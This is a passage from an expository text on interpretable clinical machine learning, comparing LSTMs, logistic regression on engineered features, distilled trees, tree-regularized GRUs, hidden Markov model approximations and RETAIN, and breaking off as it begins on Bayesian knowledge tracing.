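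Lipton and colleagues divided each stay into hours. Staff typically check vital signs about once an hour, but they take blood for tests such as glucose only about once a day, so most hours have no glucose value. Suppose a child's glucose is 110 in the first hour and 180 in the fourth, with no test in between. There are two simple ways to fill the gap, and a flag can mark the filled values:

| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 |
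|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-filled | 110 | 110 | 110 | 180 |
| Zero-filled | 110 | 0 | 0 | 180 |
| Missingness flag | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The best LSTM used zero-filled values and flags, or 26 numbers per hour, and had two layers of 128 cells.

A linear model gains less from the missing-value flags than an LSTM does. If a variable has weight 0.5 and its flag has weight 0.2, every missing value adds 0.2 to the score, as a measured value of 0.4 would. The linear model can learn which value to substitute, but the substitute is the same for every patient. An LSTM can take context into account, which matters because a missing heart rate might mean that one child has gone for a walk and that another is having an emergency.

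To help the simpler models, Lipton and colleagues computed 12 statistics for each of the 13 variables: the first and last values and their difference, the minimum and maximum, the mean and standard deviation, the median and two other percentiles, and the slope and intercept of a fitted line. Computing these over the whole stay, the first 12 hours, the last 12 hours and the time in between gives 12 × 13 × 4 = 624 features. Eight more statistics describe when measurements were missing, such as the share of hours without a value and how often the variable switches between measured and missing, and add 8 × 13 × 4 = 416 features.

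### How much of the gap the features close

Lipton and colleagues' main metric is micro AUC, the area under the ROC curve computed on the pooled predictions for all patients and diagnoses. A model can do fairly well on it just by giving every patient higher probabilities for common diagnoses than for rare ones. Macro AUC removes this advantage by computing the area separately for each diagnosis and averaging.

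| Model | Inputs | Micro AUC | Macro AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of each diagnosis | none | 0.7128 | 0.5000 |
| Logistic regression | hourly values and flags | 0.8242 | 0.7442 |
| Logistic regression | 1,040 features | 0.8472 | 0.7752 |
| Feed-forward network | hourly values and flags | 0.8419 | 0.7805 |
| Feed-forward network | 1,040 features | 0.8669 | 0.8160 |
| LSTM | hourly values and flags | 0.8730 | 0.8250 |

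Logistic regression and the feed-forward network, which has no memory, can't handle stays of varying length. For the hourly data, Lipton and colleagues therefore gave them three 12-hour stretches from the beginning, middle and end of each stay.

The engineered features close 47% of the gap between logistic regression and the LSTM ((0.8472 − 0.8242) / (0.8730 − 0.8242)), and 80% of the gap between the feed-forward network and the LSTM (0.0250 / 0.0311). If the baseline is instead logistic regression on hourly data, the feed-forward network with engineered features closes 88% of the gap, but some of that gain comes from using a more flexible model.

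The remaining gap looks smaller when the models are used to suggest diagnoses to a doctor. Of the ten diagnoses each model ranks highest for a patient, an average of 1.215 are correct for the LSTM and 1.165 for logistic regression with engineered features. The LSTM finds one more correct diagnosis for every 20 patients. On this measure, the engineered features close 71% of the gap between logistic regression and the LSTM.

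Lipton and colleagues didn't test gradient-boosted trees, which might have come closer to the LSTM's performance than logistic regression did because, like the LSTM, they can combine features nonlinearly.

### Can anyone read a thousand features?

Lipton and colleagues argue that a linear model is only as readable as its features. If engineers must make the features obscure to improve accuracy, the model may lose its main advantage. The LSTM is more complex, but its inputs are ordinary measurements, which a post-hoc explanation can refer to.

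In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) distinguishes several properties that people call interpretability. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in reasonable time, and decomposable if every input and weight has an intuitive meaning. A linear model stops being simulatable when it has too many features, and stops being decomposable when those features are heavily engineered. It still has a third property, algorithmic transparency, because training provably converges to a unique solution.

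The 1,040 features weaken the first two properties. Logistic regression needs a weight for each pair of feature and diagnosis, about 133,000 in total. By my count, the LSTM has about 227,000 weights, less than twice as many. Some of the features also have little clinical meaning, such as the standard deviation of the missingness flag, which is highest when half the values are missing and zero when all or none are. This feature lets a linear model treat moderate testing differently from both extremes.

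Even simple features can have misleading weights if they overlap. Suppose a diagnosis depends only on the last heart rate, with a weight of 0.6. The model also receives the first heart rate and the difference between the two. It can compute the same score in another way:

0.2 × first + 0.4 × last + 0.2 × (last − first) = 0.6 × last

Lipton and colleagues trained logistic regression with a penalty on the sum of squared weights. Other things being equal, this penalty favours the version on the left, whose squared weights add up to 0.24 instead of 0.36. A doctor reading the weights would conclude that the first heart rate matters, although changing it has no effect on the score if the last heart rate stays the same. The sum and difference of two decayed counts in the first section had the same problem, except that here every feature has a name.

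The LSTM has the advantage of intelligible inputs. The clinicians in Zytek and colleagues' study often preferred a pulse trace to its mean, and a doctor can check an explanation that points to a fall in blood pressure at 3 a.m. against the patient's chart. But a two-day stay has 48 × 26 = 1,248 inputs, and knowing what each one means doesn't show what the network computes from them. As with TimeSHAP, an attribution can identify the important hours without showing what the hidden state stores about them.

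Logistic regression also has an advantage missing from the argument, because its features' contributions add up exactly before the final conversion to a probability. A hospital can therefore combine all 80 heart-rate features into one figure. In the example above, the total contribution of heart rate is the same whichever weights the model uses. The hospital could report how much each of the 13 variables raised or lowered the score compared with a reference patient. For an LSTM, it would have to estimate such figures by changing the inputs, or train a simpler model to imitate the network.

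### The case for fewer features

The argument against a thousand features doesn't apply to a model that uses ten. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) reproduces a short list of rules for estimating the risk of stroke. A patient over 60 with hemiplegia (paralysis of one side of the body) has a risk of 58.9%. Otherwise, a patient with a cerebrovascular disorder has a risk of 47.8%, and so on. A doctor can apply the list without a computer and see which rule produced the estimate.

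Lipton and colleagues didn't test a small set of features, so their results don't show how much accuracy a small set would lose. They deliberately chose statistics that would suit any task and used the same ones for all 128 diagnoses. A model for a single diagnosis might need far fewer features. Diabetic ketoacidosis, for example, involves high blood glucose and low blood pH, which are both among the 13 variables. An LSTM given only forward-filled measurements identified it almost perfectly, and a rule based on glucose and pH might come close.

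For other diagnoses, a small set might leave out important patterns. Hospitals could check by asking clinicians to choose 10 or 20 features for each diagnosis, then measuring how much of the gap those features close. If 10 features closed 40% of the gap and 1,040 closed 47%, few people would have a good reason to prefer the larger set.

### Predicting a diagnosis from which tests doctors order

Lipton and colleagues also trained an LSTM on the flags alone. Its input showed only whether staff had recorded each variable in each hour, not the heart rates, glucose levels or other results. Its micro AUC was 0.8409, compared with 0.8242 for the best logistic regression on hourly data and 0.8396 for logistic regression on the 624 measurement features.

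The value of the flags varies between diagnoses. The table shows AUCs for three LSTMs, with forward-filling where they received measurements:

| Diagnosis | Measurements only | Measurements and flags | Flags only |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-stage renal disease, on dialysis | 0.855 | 0.880 | 0.904 |
| Acute renal failure | 0.924 | 0.951 | 0.951 |
| Acute respiratory failure | 0.841 | 0.839 | 0.836 |
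| Scoliosis | 0.914 | 0.897 | 0.844 |
| Seizure disorder | 0.761 | 0.794 | 0.643 |

The test set contains only about 1,040 stays, of which about 20 involve acute renal failure and 25 end-stage renal disease, so small differences for those two diagnoses mean little. Still, for some diagnoses the pattern of testing is about as informative as the results of the tests.

This is less surprising given that the models use data from the whole stay. By the end of the stay, doctors may have suspected or confirmed the diagnosis and ordered tests because of it, so the model can infer what the doctors already believed. This may be useful for filling in missing diagnosis codes, but a model meant to warn doctors before they suspect a disease couldn't rely on it.

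The link between frequent testing and severe illness can also change. If the hospital started measuring every patient's glucose every four hours, a model that relied on this link might overestimate everyone's risk. If doctors used the model to decide whom to test, a low score could lead to fewer tests, which could lower the score further.

Engineers can remove the 416 missingness features from logistic regression, which lowers its micro AUC only from 0.8472 to 0.8396. Removing the same information from an LSTM is harder. Without missingness flags, the LSTM did better with zero-filling (0.8662) than with forward-filling (0.8600), whereas the simpler models on hourly data did worse with zero-filling. Lipton and colleagues suspect that the LSTM learned to recognise the zeros as missing values. With forward-filling, it could detect exact repeats instead.

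They also point out that removing the flags can't remove every trace of treatment, since drugs and procedures affect the measurements themselves. Removing these traces isn't always desirable either, because doctors reading a chart routinely infer what their colleagues suspected from the tests those colleagues ordered.

In a more recent study, *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records*, Du, Adamek and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on diagnoses, prescriptions, procedures and laboratory tests. They then removed the test results but kept the record that each test had taken place. The area under the ROC curve fell only from 0.682 to 0.676 for predicting whether a patient would lose control of their asthma, but from 0.867 to 0.698 for predicting low blood sodium. Du and colleagues warn that an attribution to a laboratory test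 may partly reflect where and why a doctor ordered it, because some tests are much more common in hospital than in routine care.

### The pneumonia patients with asthma

*Intelligible Models for Healthcare* (Caruana et al., 2015) gives the best-known example of a model learning the effects of treatment. Caruana and colleagues used data on 14,199 pneumonia patients to predict who would die, so that a hospital could give priority to those at highest risk. Their model learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die, even though asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. *Interpretable machine learning* explains that these patients had survived more often because they had received aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit could have denied them that treatment.

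An ordinary accuracy test wouldn't reveal the problem. Suppose 10% of patients without asthma die. Patients with asthma all receive intensive care, and 6% of them die, but 20% would die without that care. A model that predicts 6% for patients with asthma will be correct on any new records from the same hospital. It will become wrong only when doctors act on it and send those patients home. Unlike Facebook, which learns the outcome whether or not it prefetches, a hospital can't observe how an intensively treated patient would have fared at home.

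Caruana and colleagues noticed the problem because their model was readable. It adds up a separate contribution from each feature and from some pairs of features, so a doctor can look at the effect of asthma on its own. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) reports that such models are about as accurate as random forests and neural networks on data with a moderate number of meaningful features. But the model still learned a misleading pattern, even though it was readable. A logistic regression with an asthma feature would probably learn the same pattern, and an LSTM could learn it from a history of inhaler prescriptions, where it might go unnoticed.

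A doctor who reviews 40 effects will probably question a protective effect of asthma, but that effect would be much easier to miss among 1,040 weights, especially if several overlapping features shared it.

The error may be hard to correct even after it is found. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* suggests adding a feature for aggressive treatment and retraining, after which the model would probably show that asthma itself raises the risk. But if every patient with asthma received such treatment, the data contain no examples of asthma patients who went without it. Any prediction for those patients would depend on the assumption that treatment helps people with asthma about as much as it helps others. Doctors would need to judge whether that is plausible, because more data of the same kind wouldn't settle it.

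### Counts against pretrained models in 2025 and 2026

As in banking, newer studies of health records mostly use transformers and other sequence models that researchers first train on many patient histories without a specific task. A simple classifier then predicts each outcome from the model's embeddings.

Software can now generate the aggregation features that were once built by hand. *MEDS-Tab* (Oufattole, Bergamaschi and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that computes counts, sums and other statistics for every code in a set of health records, over any choice of time windows. MIMIC-IV, a public hospital dataset, has around 30,000 codes, so counts alone over five windows would produce about 150,000 features, over 20 times as many as the bank's LightGBM model used.

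In *A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records*, Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues (2025) compared such features with six pretrained models on 14 tasks, using the records of about 6.7 million patients at Columbia University's medical centre. For each task, they reported the best of four simple models: logistic regression or boosted trees, each trained on either plain counts or MEDS-Tab's features. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for half of the tasks. Mamba is the pretrained model most like a gated recurrent network. MOTOR, a transformer that learns to predict when future events will occur, did best overall.

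| Outcome | Best simple model | Mamba | MOTOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia after an earlier psychosis | 0.807 | 0.708 | 0.759 |
| Chronic lymphocytic leukaemia | 0.720 | 0.650 | 0.619 |
| Ischaemic stroke | 0.882 | 0.865 | 0.876 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.765 | 0.757 | 0.780 |
| Hospital stay over seven days | 0.829 | 0.784 | 0.853 |
| Type 2 diabetes | 0.714 | 0.744 | 0.809 |
| Coeliac disease | 0.581 | 0.637 | 0.789 |

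The simple models beat all six pretrained models on the first three outcomes, though their lead for stroke is within the margin of error. They beat Mamba on nine of the 14 tasks but beat MOTOR on only those three.

Jeanselme and colleagues suggest that pretraining may fail to capture conditions that are rare in their data, such as leukaemia and stroke. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because about a fifth of the patients in the schizophrenia task developed the condition, and MOTOR had its largest lead on coeliac disease, which is also rare.

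Results on EHRSHOT, a public benchmark with the records of 6,739 Stanford patients, depend heavily on how researchers construct the counts. *CEHR-XGPT* (2025) reproduces benchmark results in which CLMBR, a pretrained transformer, scores 82.4% on outcomes such as readmission, compared with 77.4% for boosted trees on counts. For new diagnoses, logistic regression on counts scores 74.9%, higher than CLMBR's 70.7%. *LLMs can construct powerful representations and streamline sample-efficient supervised learning* (2026) reports that CLMBR was pretrained on 2.57 million patients, and still uses windowed counts as a baseline.

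Gao, Wolpin and colleagues obtained better results with fewer features in *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong* (2025). They grouped detailed codes into 388 categories, such as ischaemic heart diseases or beta blockers, and counted each category over the past year and over all earlier years. When they used each patient's earliest prediction date, the better of their two classifiers outperformed CLMBR on seven of eight tasks with these 776 features. The seven included readmission and two other hospital outcomes on which CLMBR leads in the benchmark results. The studies also differ in their classifiers, and Gao and colleagues kept only one prediction per patient at a time.

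Grouping the codes improved the count-based models on every task, and the broader categories are also easier to review. Gao and colleagues examined which features mattered most to boosted trees on four tasks, and the top five always came from the past year. The exact order of older events therefore seems to add little, which may be why counts do well here.

In that study, a pipeline in which one language model summarises the record and another classifies the summary did better than counts on three of the eight tasks, including readmission (0.776 against 0.741). The pipeline used language models from 2024 or earlier, so current ones might do better still.

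Pretrained models are most useful when a hospital has few labelled examples. With small training sets at Columbia, MOTOR's average area under the ROC curve was 0.69, compared with 0.63 for the best simple models. But its probabilities were less reliable, with an average calibration error of 0.08 against 0.04. That matters if doctors use the probability itself and not just the ranking of patients. Using a model trained elsewhere may not help, since a Mamba model trained at Stanford did worse at Columbia than simple models trained on local data.

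In Du and colleagues' recent asthma study, RETAIN, a recurrent model designed to be interpretable, scored 0.593 for loss of asthma control. Boosted trees on counts scored 0.647 and the pretrained transformer 0.682, so a recurrent model does not necessarily outperform counts.

With large training sets at Columbia, the simple models were less fair than MOTOR despite their readable features. Their area under the ROC curve differed by 0.14 on average between groups defined by sex, race and how often patients used health care, compared with 0.06 for MOTOR. Jeanselme and colleagues urge caution because race was missing from most records.

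## Clinical recurrent networks approximated by trees and hidden Markov models

If a hospital finds that a recurrent network is more accurate than a model that uses counts, it can also try to make the network easier to understand. Researchers have trained decision trees to imitate clinical networks, trained the networks so that shorter trees can imitate them, grouped hidden states into a few dozen that people can inspect, and designed networks whose last step is a readable sum. Such an approximation is useful if it matches the network closely and a clinician can follow it. If it also suggests features for a simpler model, the hospital may no longer need the network.

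### Training trees on a network's probabilities

Che, Purushotham and colleagues (2015), in *Distilling Knowledge from Deep Networks with Applications to Healthcare Domain*, worked with the records of 398 children in intensive care. They used distillation, which trains a simple model on the outputs of a complex one:

1. Train a network to predict an outcome, such as death, from the patients' records.
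2. Run the network on the same patients and save its probabilities.
3. Train gradient-boosted trees to predict those probabilities from the original measurements.

In the third step, the trees learn from the network's probabilities, without access to the true outcomes or the hidden states. These probabilities are soft targets, unlike the hard labels 0 (survived) and 1 (died). If two children survived and the network gave them risks of death of 0.05 and 0.45, both would have the hard label 0, but their soft targets would preserve the difference in estimated risk.

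Soft targets can also be less noisy than the labels. If ten similar children each have a 30% risk of dying, one might die, or five might. The share who die has a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points, so trees trained on the labels may learn a risk far from 30%. A network that has learned the risk correctly from all the patients will give each of the ten a probability near 0.3. Liu, Che and Purushotham (2021) give a similar explanation in their patent on the method, *Interpretable Deep Learning Framework for Mining and Predictive Modeling of Health Care*. The advantage disappears if the network has memorised the training outcomes, because its probabilities will then be close to 0 or 1. The trees also learn any mistakes the network makes.

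In a follow-up, Che, Purushotham and Liu, in *Interpretable Deep Models for ICU Outcome Prediction*, applied distillation to children with acute lung injury. They predicted deaths and ventilator-free days. The patent contains results that seem to come from the same study, in which the best network combined a GRU with a feed-forward network for information that doesn't change during the stay. The table gives areas under the ROC curve:

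| Task | Plain boosted trees | Network | Trees imitating a network | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality, 2015 study | 0.723 | 0.773 | 0.767 | 88% |
| Mortality, patent | 0.720 | 0.781 | 0.790 | 114% |
| Ventilator-free days, patent | 0.753 | 0.790 | 0.789 | 98% |

The imitating trees closed nearly all of the gap without any new features. This suggests that the daily measurements already contained most of what the networks used, but that the plain trees had too few outcomes to learn it from. Engineers could check this by training trees on soft targets from another set of trees. If that closed the gap equally well, the benefit would come from smoother targets rather than from anything the network had learned about sequences.

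The exact shares are uncertain because the datasets are small. In the patent, the mortality scores of the network and the imitating trees differ by 0.009, and each score has a reported spread of about 0.03. The patent also lists only the best imitating model for each task, which makes the method look slightly better than it is.

These scores don't show how closely the trees reproduce the network's predictions. Two models can have the same area under the curve and still make different predictions for many cases, as the fraud models did. The trees that scored 0.790 can't be an exact copy of a network that scored 0.781.

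Boosted trees are also hard for a clinician to follow. One tree in the patent starts with the child's lung injury score on the first day, then checks the oxygenation index or the blood's acid–base balance. That tree is readable, but the prediction adds up the results of many like it. The five most important features for mortality account for only 19% of the total importance. A doctor could work through a single tree by hand, but when Che and colleagues trained one to imitate the LSTM, it scored 0.712, less than the plain boosted trees.

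When used to find features, distillation mainly changes which existing measurements look important. In the patent, the plain trees relied most on blood oxygen on day 2, while the imitating trees relied most on acid–base balance on day 0. Only two features rank in the top five for both kinds of tree. An engineer could turn a frequent combination of conditions in the imitating trees into a new feature, but neither the paper's results nor the patent's show whether this would help a simpler model.

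### Penalising long decision paths during training

A network trained only for accuracy may need a very large tree to imitate it. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, therefore changed the network itself. They trained GRUs to minimise two quantities together:

prediction error + λ × average path length

The path length is the number of yes-or-no questions answered before a tree reaches a prediction. Suppose the first question is whether a patient is breathing more than 30 times a minute. The answer is enough to make a prediction for 60 of 100 patients, but the other 40 need a second question, about blood oxygen. The average path length is (60 × 1 + 40 × 2) / 100 = 1.4. Wu and colleagues preferred this measure to the total size of the tree, which would also penalise a tree that is short for most patients but needs extra questions for a few unusual ones. The number λ sets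 the strength of the penalty.

To find the path length at any point in training, one can run the GRU on the training patients, convert its probabilities to yes or no, fit a tree to these answers and count the questions. But the usual training method also requires knowing how a tiny change in each weight would change the penalty. Most tiny changes leave the tree unchanged, and a few add or remove a branch, so the path length has no useful slope.

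Wu and colleagues solved this with a second network, which takes all the GRU's weights as input and estimates the path length. Its estimate changes smoothly with the weights, so training can use gradient descent. The second network has only 25 hidden units, while the 100-unit GRU that they trained on sepsis patients has 41,400 weights. They typically trained the second network on about 100 examples of weights and true path lengths. They kept its estimates close to the true path length by adding examples with random weights, discarding old examples and retraining it regularly.

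They tested the method on 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis, using 35 hourly measurements to predict five outcomes. The table gives the average number of questions per outcome and the area under the ROC curve for two of the outcomes, the need for mechanical ventilation and a measure of treatment with vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure):

| Model | Questions per outcome | Ventilation | Vasopressors |
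|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 6.5 | 0.824 | 0.739 |
| Decision tree trained on the outcomes | 15.2 | 0.851 | 0.744 |
| GRU with 100 units, no penalty | 18.8 | 0.878 | 0.798 |
| Same GRU, λ = 70 | 12.2 | 0.881 | 0.799 |
| Same GRU, λ = 2,000 | 9.6 | 0.834 | 0.762 |
| Same GRU, λ = 5,000 | 5.2 | 0.675 | 0.667 |
| GRU with 5 units, no penalty | 9.1 | 0.880 | 0.787 |

A moderate penalty shortened the paths by about a third without reducing accuracy. The stronger penalty of 2,000 lowered scores by 0.045 for ventilation and 0.036 for vasopressors. With a penalty of 5,000, the GRU did worse than logistic regression. Wu and colleagues also tried the usual penalties on large weights, but their own method scored 0.05 to 0.1 higher for trees with two to ten questions.

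However, the last row of the table weakens the case for the penalty on these data. A GRU with five units had slightly shorter trees than the large GRU with λ = 2,000, and it predicted better. Using fewer units would have been a simpler way to get the same result. The penalty was more useful in a second dataset, on 53,236 patients with HIV. For mortality, the large GRU with λ = 2,000 scored 0.817 and had shorter trees than the five-unit GRU, which scored 0.681. Without a penalty, the large GRU scored 0.822.

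All of these scores are for the GRUs, and a tree's own predictions may be less accurate. On the sepsis and HIV data, the trees agreed with their GRUs on 81% to 93% of test examples. An expert in sepsis treatment looked at two of the sepsis trees and found the one for ventilation sensible, because all its splits concerned breathing. The one for deaths in hospital was stranger, because it gave some young patients without organ failure a high risk and others with organ failure a low one.

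Wu and colleagues suggest that variables missing from the data could explain this pattern. But the tree and the GRU agreed least on hospital mortality, at 81%. That figure is for a GRU with 50 units, while the expert saw trees from one with 100. The odd rule may therefore come from the tree rather than the network, and a clinician who can see only the tree cannot tell which.

The method could help engineers find features, although Wu and colleagues didn't use it for this. Their trees appear to split only on current measurements. If so, a strong penalty pushes the GRU towards ignoring the patient's history, which may be partly why accuracy falls. Engineers could instead give the tree aggregation features, such as the change in blood pressure over six hours, and see which ones make its predictions match those of an unpenalised GRU more often. Those features would be good candidates for a simpler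 model.

### A tree that agrees on 95% of patients

As with the lender's surrogate, high overall agreement can hide serious errors. Suppose a network assesses 1,000 patients with infections, and a tree imitates it with a single question about lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen:

| Patients | Number | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| High lactate | 100 | high risk | high risk |
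| Normal lactate, urine output falling for six hours | 50 | high risk | low risk |
| Normal lactate, steady urine output | 850 | low risk | low risk |

The tree agrees with the network on 950 of the 1,000 patients (95%). But the network flags 150 patients as being at high risk of kidney failure, and the tree labels 50 of them low risk. A doctor who uses the tree to find out why the network flagged one of those 50 will find only reasons to classify the patient as low risk.

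The 95% agreement is also less impressive than it sounds, because a tree with no splits that always predicted low risk would agree on 85%. Wu and colleagues don't report this baseline for their trees, and it could be high for outcomes that the GRU rarely predicts.

The tree and the network may make the same predictions from different variables. The network might have flagged the first 100 patients because of low blood pressure, while the tree flagged them because of high lactate, which happened to accompany it in this group. The two models would agree until a patient arrived with only one of these signs. The hospital can test the tree's explanation by changing the record and running the network again, as with the loan applicant's midday withdrawals. If lowering the lactate value doesn't lower the network's risk estimate, the tree's explanation is wrong.

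Using several trees can improve agreement. In *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, Wu and Parbhoo (2019) train a network so that a separate short tree can imitate it in each of several regions that people define in advance. In the example, a second tree for patients with falling urine output would solve the problem, but someone would first have to suspect that urine output mattered.

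### Grouping hidden states into a diagram

Trees approximate a network's predictions without using its hidden state. Other researchers have tried to simplify the hidden state itself by replacing its continuous values with a small set of discrete states. A hidden Markov model is a natural choice because people can inspect each state and the probabilities of moving between states.

Krakovna and Doshi-Velez (2016), in *Increasing the Interpretability of Recurrent Neural Networks Using Hidden Markov Models*, first fitted a hidden Markov model with 20 states to the hidden states of an LSTM that predicts the next character in a text. On Shakespeare, the fitted model gave the correct character an average probability of about 6.5%, compared with 8.2% for a 20-state hidden Markov model trained directly on the text and 13% for an LSTM with 20 units. (These are geometric means, calculated from the log-likelihoods.)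 The approximation evidently lost most of what made the LSTM accurate.

They then combined the two models by training the hidden Markov model first and feeding its state probabilities into the LSTM's last layer as additional inputs. The LSTM then needs to learn only what the simpler model misses, so it can be smaller. On text, the combination usually did slightly better than an LSTM of the same size, but the advantage was smaller for larger LSTMs.

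Only one of Krakovna and Doshi-Velez's data sources is clinical. It contains six signals from hospital monitors, such as the electrocardiogram, and the task is to detect heartbeats. One dataset covers a single patient, and the other has 15 patients for training and five for testing. On the second dataset, the hidden Markov model, the LSTM and their combination all had the same log-likelihood, −0.54, with continuous measurements. Because the LSTM did no better than the hidden Markov model, this isn't a useful test of whether the method can make an accurate clinical network readable.

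In their sepsis experiments, Wu and colleagues combined a hidden Markov model with a GRU and applied the path-length penalty to the GRU's part. For ventilation, the combination reached 0.88 with an average path length of 28, while a GRU alone with the same number of units needed 60. A clinician would still have to understand the hidden Markov model and follow an average of 28 decisions through the tree.

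Krakovna and Doshi-Velez also trained decision trees to predict individual LSTM units from the preceding characters, a more systematic version of Karpathy's search for readable cells. They tested this only on text. In a combined model trained on the Linux source code, the ten units mostly tracked the symbols that mark comments, which suggests that the LSTM had spread the same information across several units. The same procedure could produce candidate features from a clinical network, since engineers can apply a tree that predicts a unit from recent measurements without running the network. The tree's accuracy would also show how much of the unit's behavior it captures.

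*DEEPSEER* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) turns a network's hidden states into a diagram for developers. It saves the hidden state after every word in the training texts, compresses each one to 20 numbers and groups them into 40 clusters. Each cluster becomes a state in the diagram, with arrows for common transitions and a list of the words that often lead to it. In a network that detects abusive comments, "stupid" and "idiot" led to the same state.

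On test data, predictions based on the clusters matched the networks' predictions for 99.9% of abusive-comment decisions, 97.0% of insincere-question decisions and 85.6% of news topics. The published algorithm assigns clusters to hidden states that the network has already computed, so high agreement shows that 40 clusters separate the predictions well, but not that someone could reproduce the predictions by following the arrows.

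In their user study, 28 graduate students examined a GRU with either DeepSeer or LIME, which explains one prediction at a time by fitting a simple linear model around it. Each student tried to explain five wrong predictions. Those using DeepSeer gave 4.3 reasonable explanations on average, compared with 1.9 for LIME, and blamed fewer irrelevant words (0.9 against 3.5). One DeepSeer user noticed that the GRU had correctly identified a sports story from the word "football", then moved to a state for world news at "UK" and stayed there. LIME couldn't have provided this explanation because it doesn't show how the network's memory changes from word to word.

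The design of the comparison somewhat favours DeepSeer, because two of its developers decided which explanations were reasonable, partly by inspecting the network's hidden states, and only the DeepSeer group could see a version of those states. The participants build models themselves and found DeepSeer more mentally demanding than LIME, so we can't conclude that a nurse or doctor would benefit from a diagram with 40 states.

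A clinical diagram might still suggest features, such as the hours since a patient entered a state that often precedes ventilation. As with *MEME*'s concept clusters, engineers would need a rule that computes the feature without the network.

### RETAIN: a readable sum with recurrent weights

Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *RETAIN*, built a network that needs no separate imitation. It predicts disease from the diagnoses, drugs and procedures recorded at each visit. Let xⱼ list the codes from visit j. The model then takes four steps:

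- embedding: vⱼ = E xⱼ, where E has one learned vector for each code
- weights: two recurrent networks read the visits from latest to earliest and produce a number αⱼ and a vector βⱼ for each visit
- summary: c = Σ αⱼ (βⱼ ⊙ vⱼ), added up over all visits
- prediction: P = σ(w · c + b)

The αⱼ are attention weights. They are positive and add up to 1, so they divide the model's attention between visits. The entries of βⱼ lie between −1 and 1, and they determine how the contents of a visit count. If code k appears at visit j, and Eₖ is its vector, the code contributes

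αⱼ × w · (βⱼ ⊙ Eₖ)

to the score before the final conversion to a probability. These contributions and the constant b add up exactly to the score. In an ordinary GRU, information from a visit passes through many nonlinear updates on its way to the prediction. In RETAIN, the recurrent networks affect the prediction only by setting the weights.

Choi and colleagues tested the model on 3,884 patients who developed heart failure and 28,903 who didn't, using 18 months of records from the US health provider Sutter Health:

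| Model | Inputs | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | code counts | 0.790 |
| Feed-forward network | code counts | 0.826 |
| GRU (two layers) | sequence of visits | 0.871 |
| RETAIN | sequence of visits | 0.871 |

RETAIN matched the GRU, so its readable last step did not reduce performance on this task. In Du and colleagues' asthma study, however, boosted trees trained on counts outperformed RETAIN.

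Choi and colleagues chose one patient with early skin problems and later heart problems to illustrate RETAIN's explanations. The model gave this patient a 24.7% risk of heart failure, with the skin codes contributing little and the recent heart codes a lot. When the researchers reversed the order of the visits, the predicted risk fell to 9.0%. A model that used only total counts would have given the same risk both times. A doctor can check each code's contribution against the patient's chart, but Choi and colleagues didn't test whether doctors found the contributions useful.

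They also added two heart drugs to the record, which lowered the predicted risk to 21.7%, and took this as a sign that proper medication can help the patient. That conclusion goes too far because RETAIN learned from ordinary records, as did the pneumonia model that associated asthma with survival. The drugs' negative contribution may reflect which patients receive them rather than what the drugs do.

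### Do attention weights explain a prediction?

The contribution RETAIN assigns to each code is exact only while the attention weights stay fixed. Suppose a patient has two visits, one with a code for heart valve disease, worth 1 point before attention, and one with a code for an irregular heartbeat, worth 3 points. If the visits receive attention weights of 0.25 and 0.75, the score is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 3 = 2.5, and the irregular heartbeat contributes 2.25 of it.

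If we delete the irregular heartbeat code and keep the weights, the score falls by 2.25, to 0.25. But the recurrent networks would also recompute the weights without the code. If they raised the first visit's weight to 0.9, the score would be 0.9, and removing the code would have lowered it by only 1.6. Both figures are correct: 2.25 is the code's contribution to the final sum, and 1.6 is how much lower the score would have been if the record had not included the code.

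Two papers from 2019 began a wider dispute about attention. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace studied text classifiers and found that attention weights often correlated poorly with other measures of a word's importance. They could also find very different weights that left a prediction almost unchanged, which makes it hard to call either set of weights the reason for the prediction.

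Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the alternative weights were artificial. Jain and Wallace had changed them separately for each text and left the rest of the model as it was, whereas a real model learns its weights together with everything else. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false, and they proposed stricter tests, including training whole models to produce different weights.

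Part of the disagreement is about what an explanation is for. A developer may accept attention weights as one of several possible explanations of how the model reached its score, but a patient can't reliably use them to learn what would have changed the result.

RETAIN applies its attention weights to the codes of a single visit. This avoids a problem in many text classifiers, where the weights apply to hidden states that already mix information from neighbouring words, so a high weight on a word may reflect the words around it. However, RETAIN's weights come from two recurrent networks with ordinary hidden states, so a clinician can see that an old diagnosis received little weight, but not why. The attention weight alone can also mislead, since β can make a heavily weighted visit lower the predicted risk. Hospitals should therefore show the contributions of individual codes, and check the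 largest ones by deleting each code and rerunning the model.

Engineers could also use the contributions to design new features, by averaging each code's contribution over many patients according to how long ago the visit took place. If heart valve disease kept its effect for a year and an irregular heartbeat lost half of its effect in two months, they could build a count for each that decays at the matching rate. The logistic regression in Choi and colleagues' comparison used plain totals over the 18 months, which contain no information about timing. Adding decayed counts to that regression would show how much of the gap between 0.790 and 0.871 comes from recency, which a simple model can represent, and how much depends on more complicated patterns in the order of visits.

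## Student models: explaining the lead of deep knowledge tracing

Tutoring software chooses exercises by predicting whether a student will answer the next question correctly, a task called knowledge tracing. In 2015, a recurrent network appeared to make these predictions far better than the readable models then in use. Other researchers asked what the network could represent that the older models could not, then extended those models to represent it too. This explained much of the network's lead without anyone examining its hidden state.

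### Four parameters per skill

Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT) is a hidden Markov model with two states. It treats each skill separately and assumes that a student either knows it or doesn't. Each skill has four parameters:

| Parameter | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | chance that the student already knows the skill | 0.30 |
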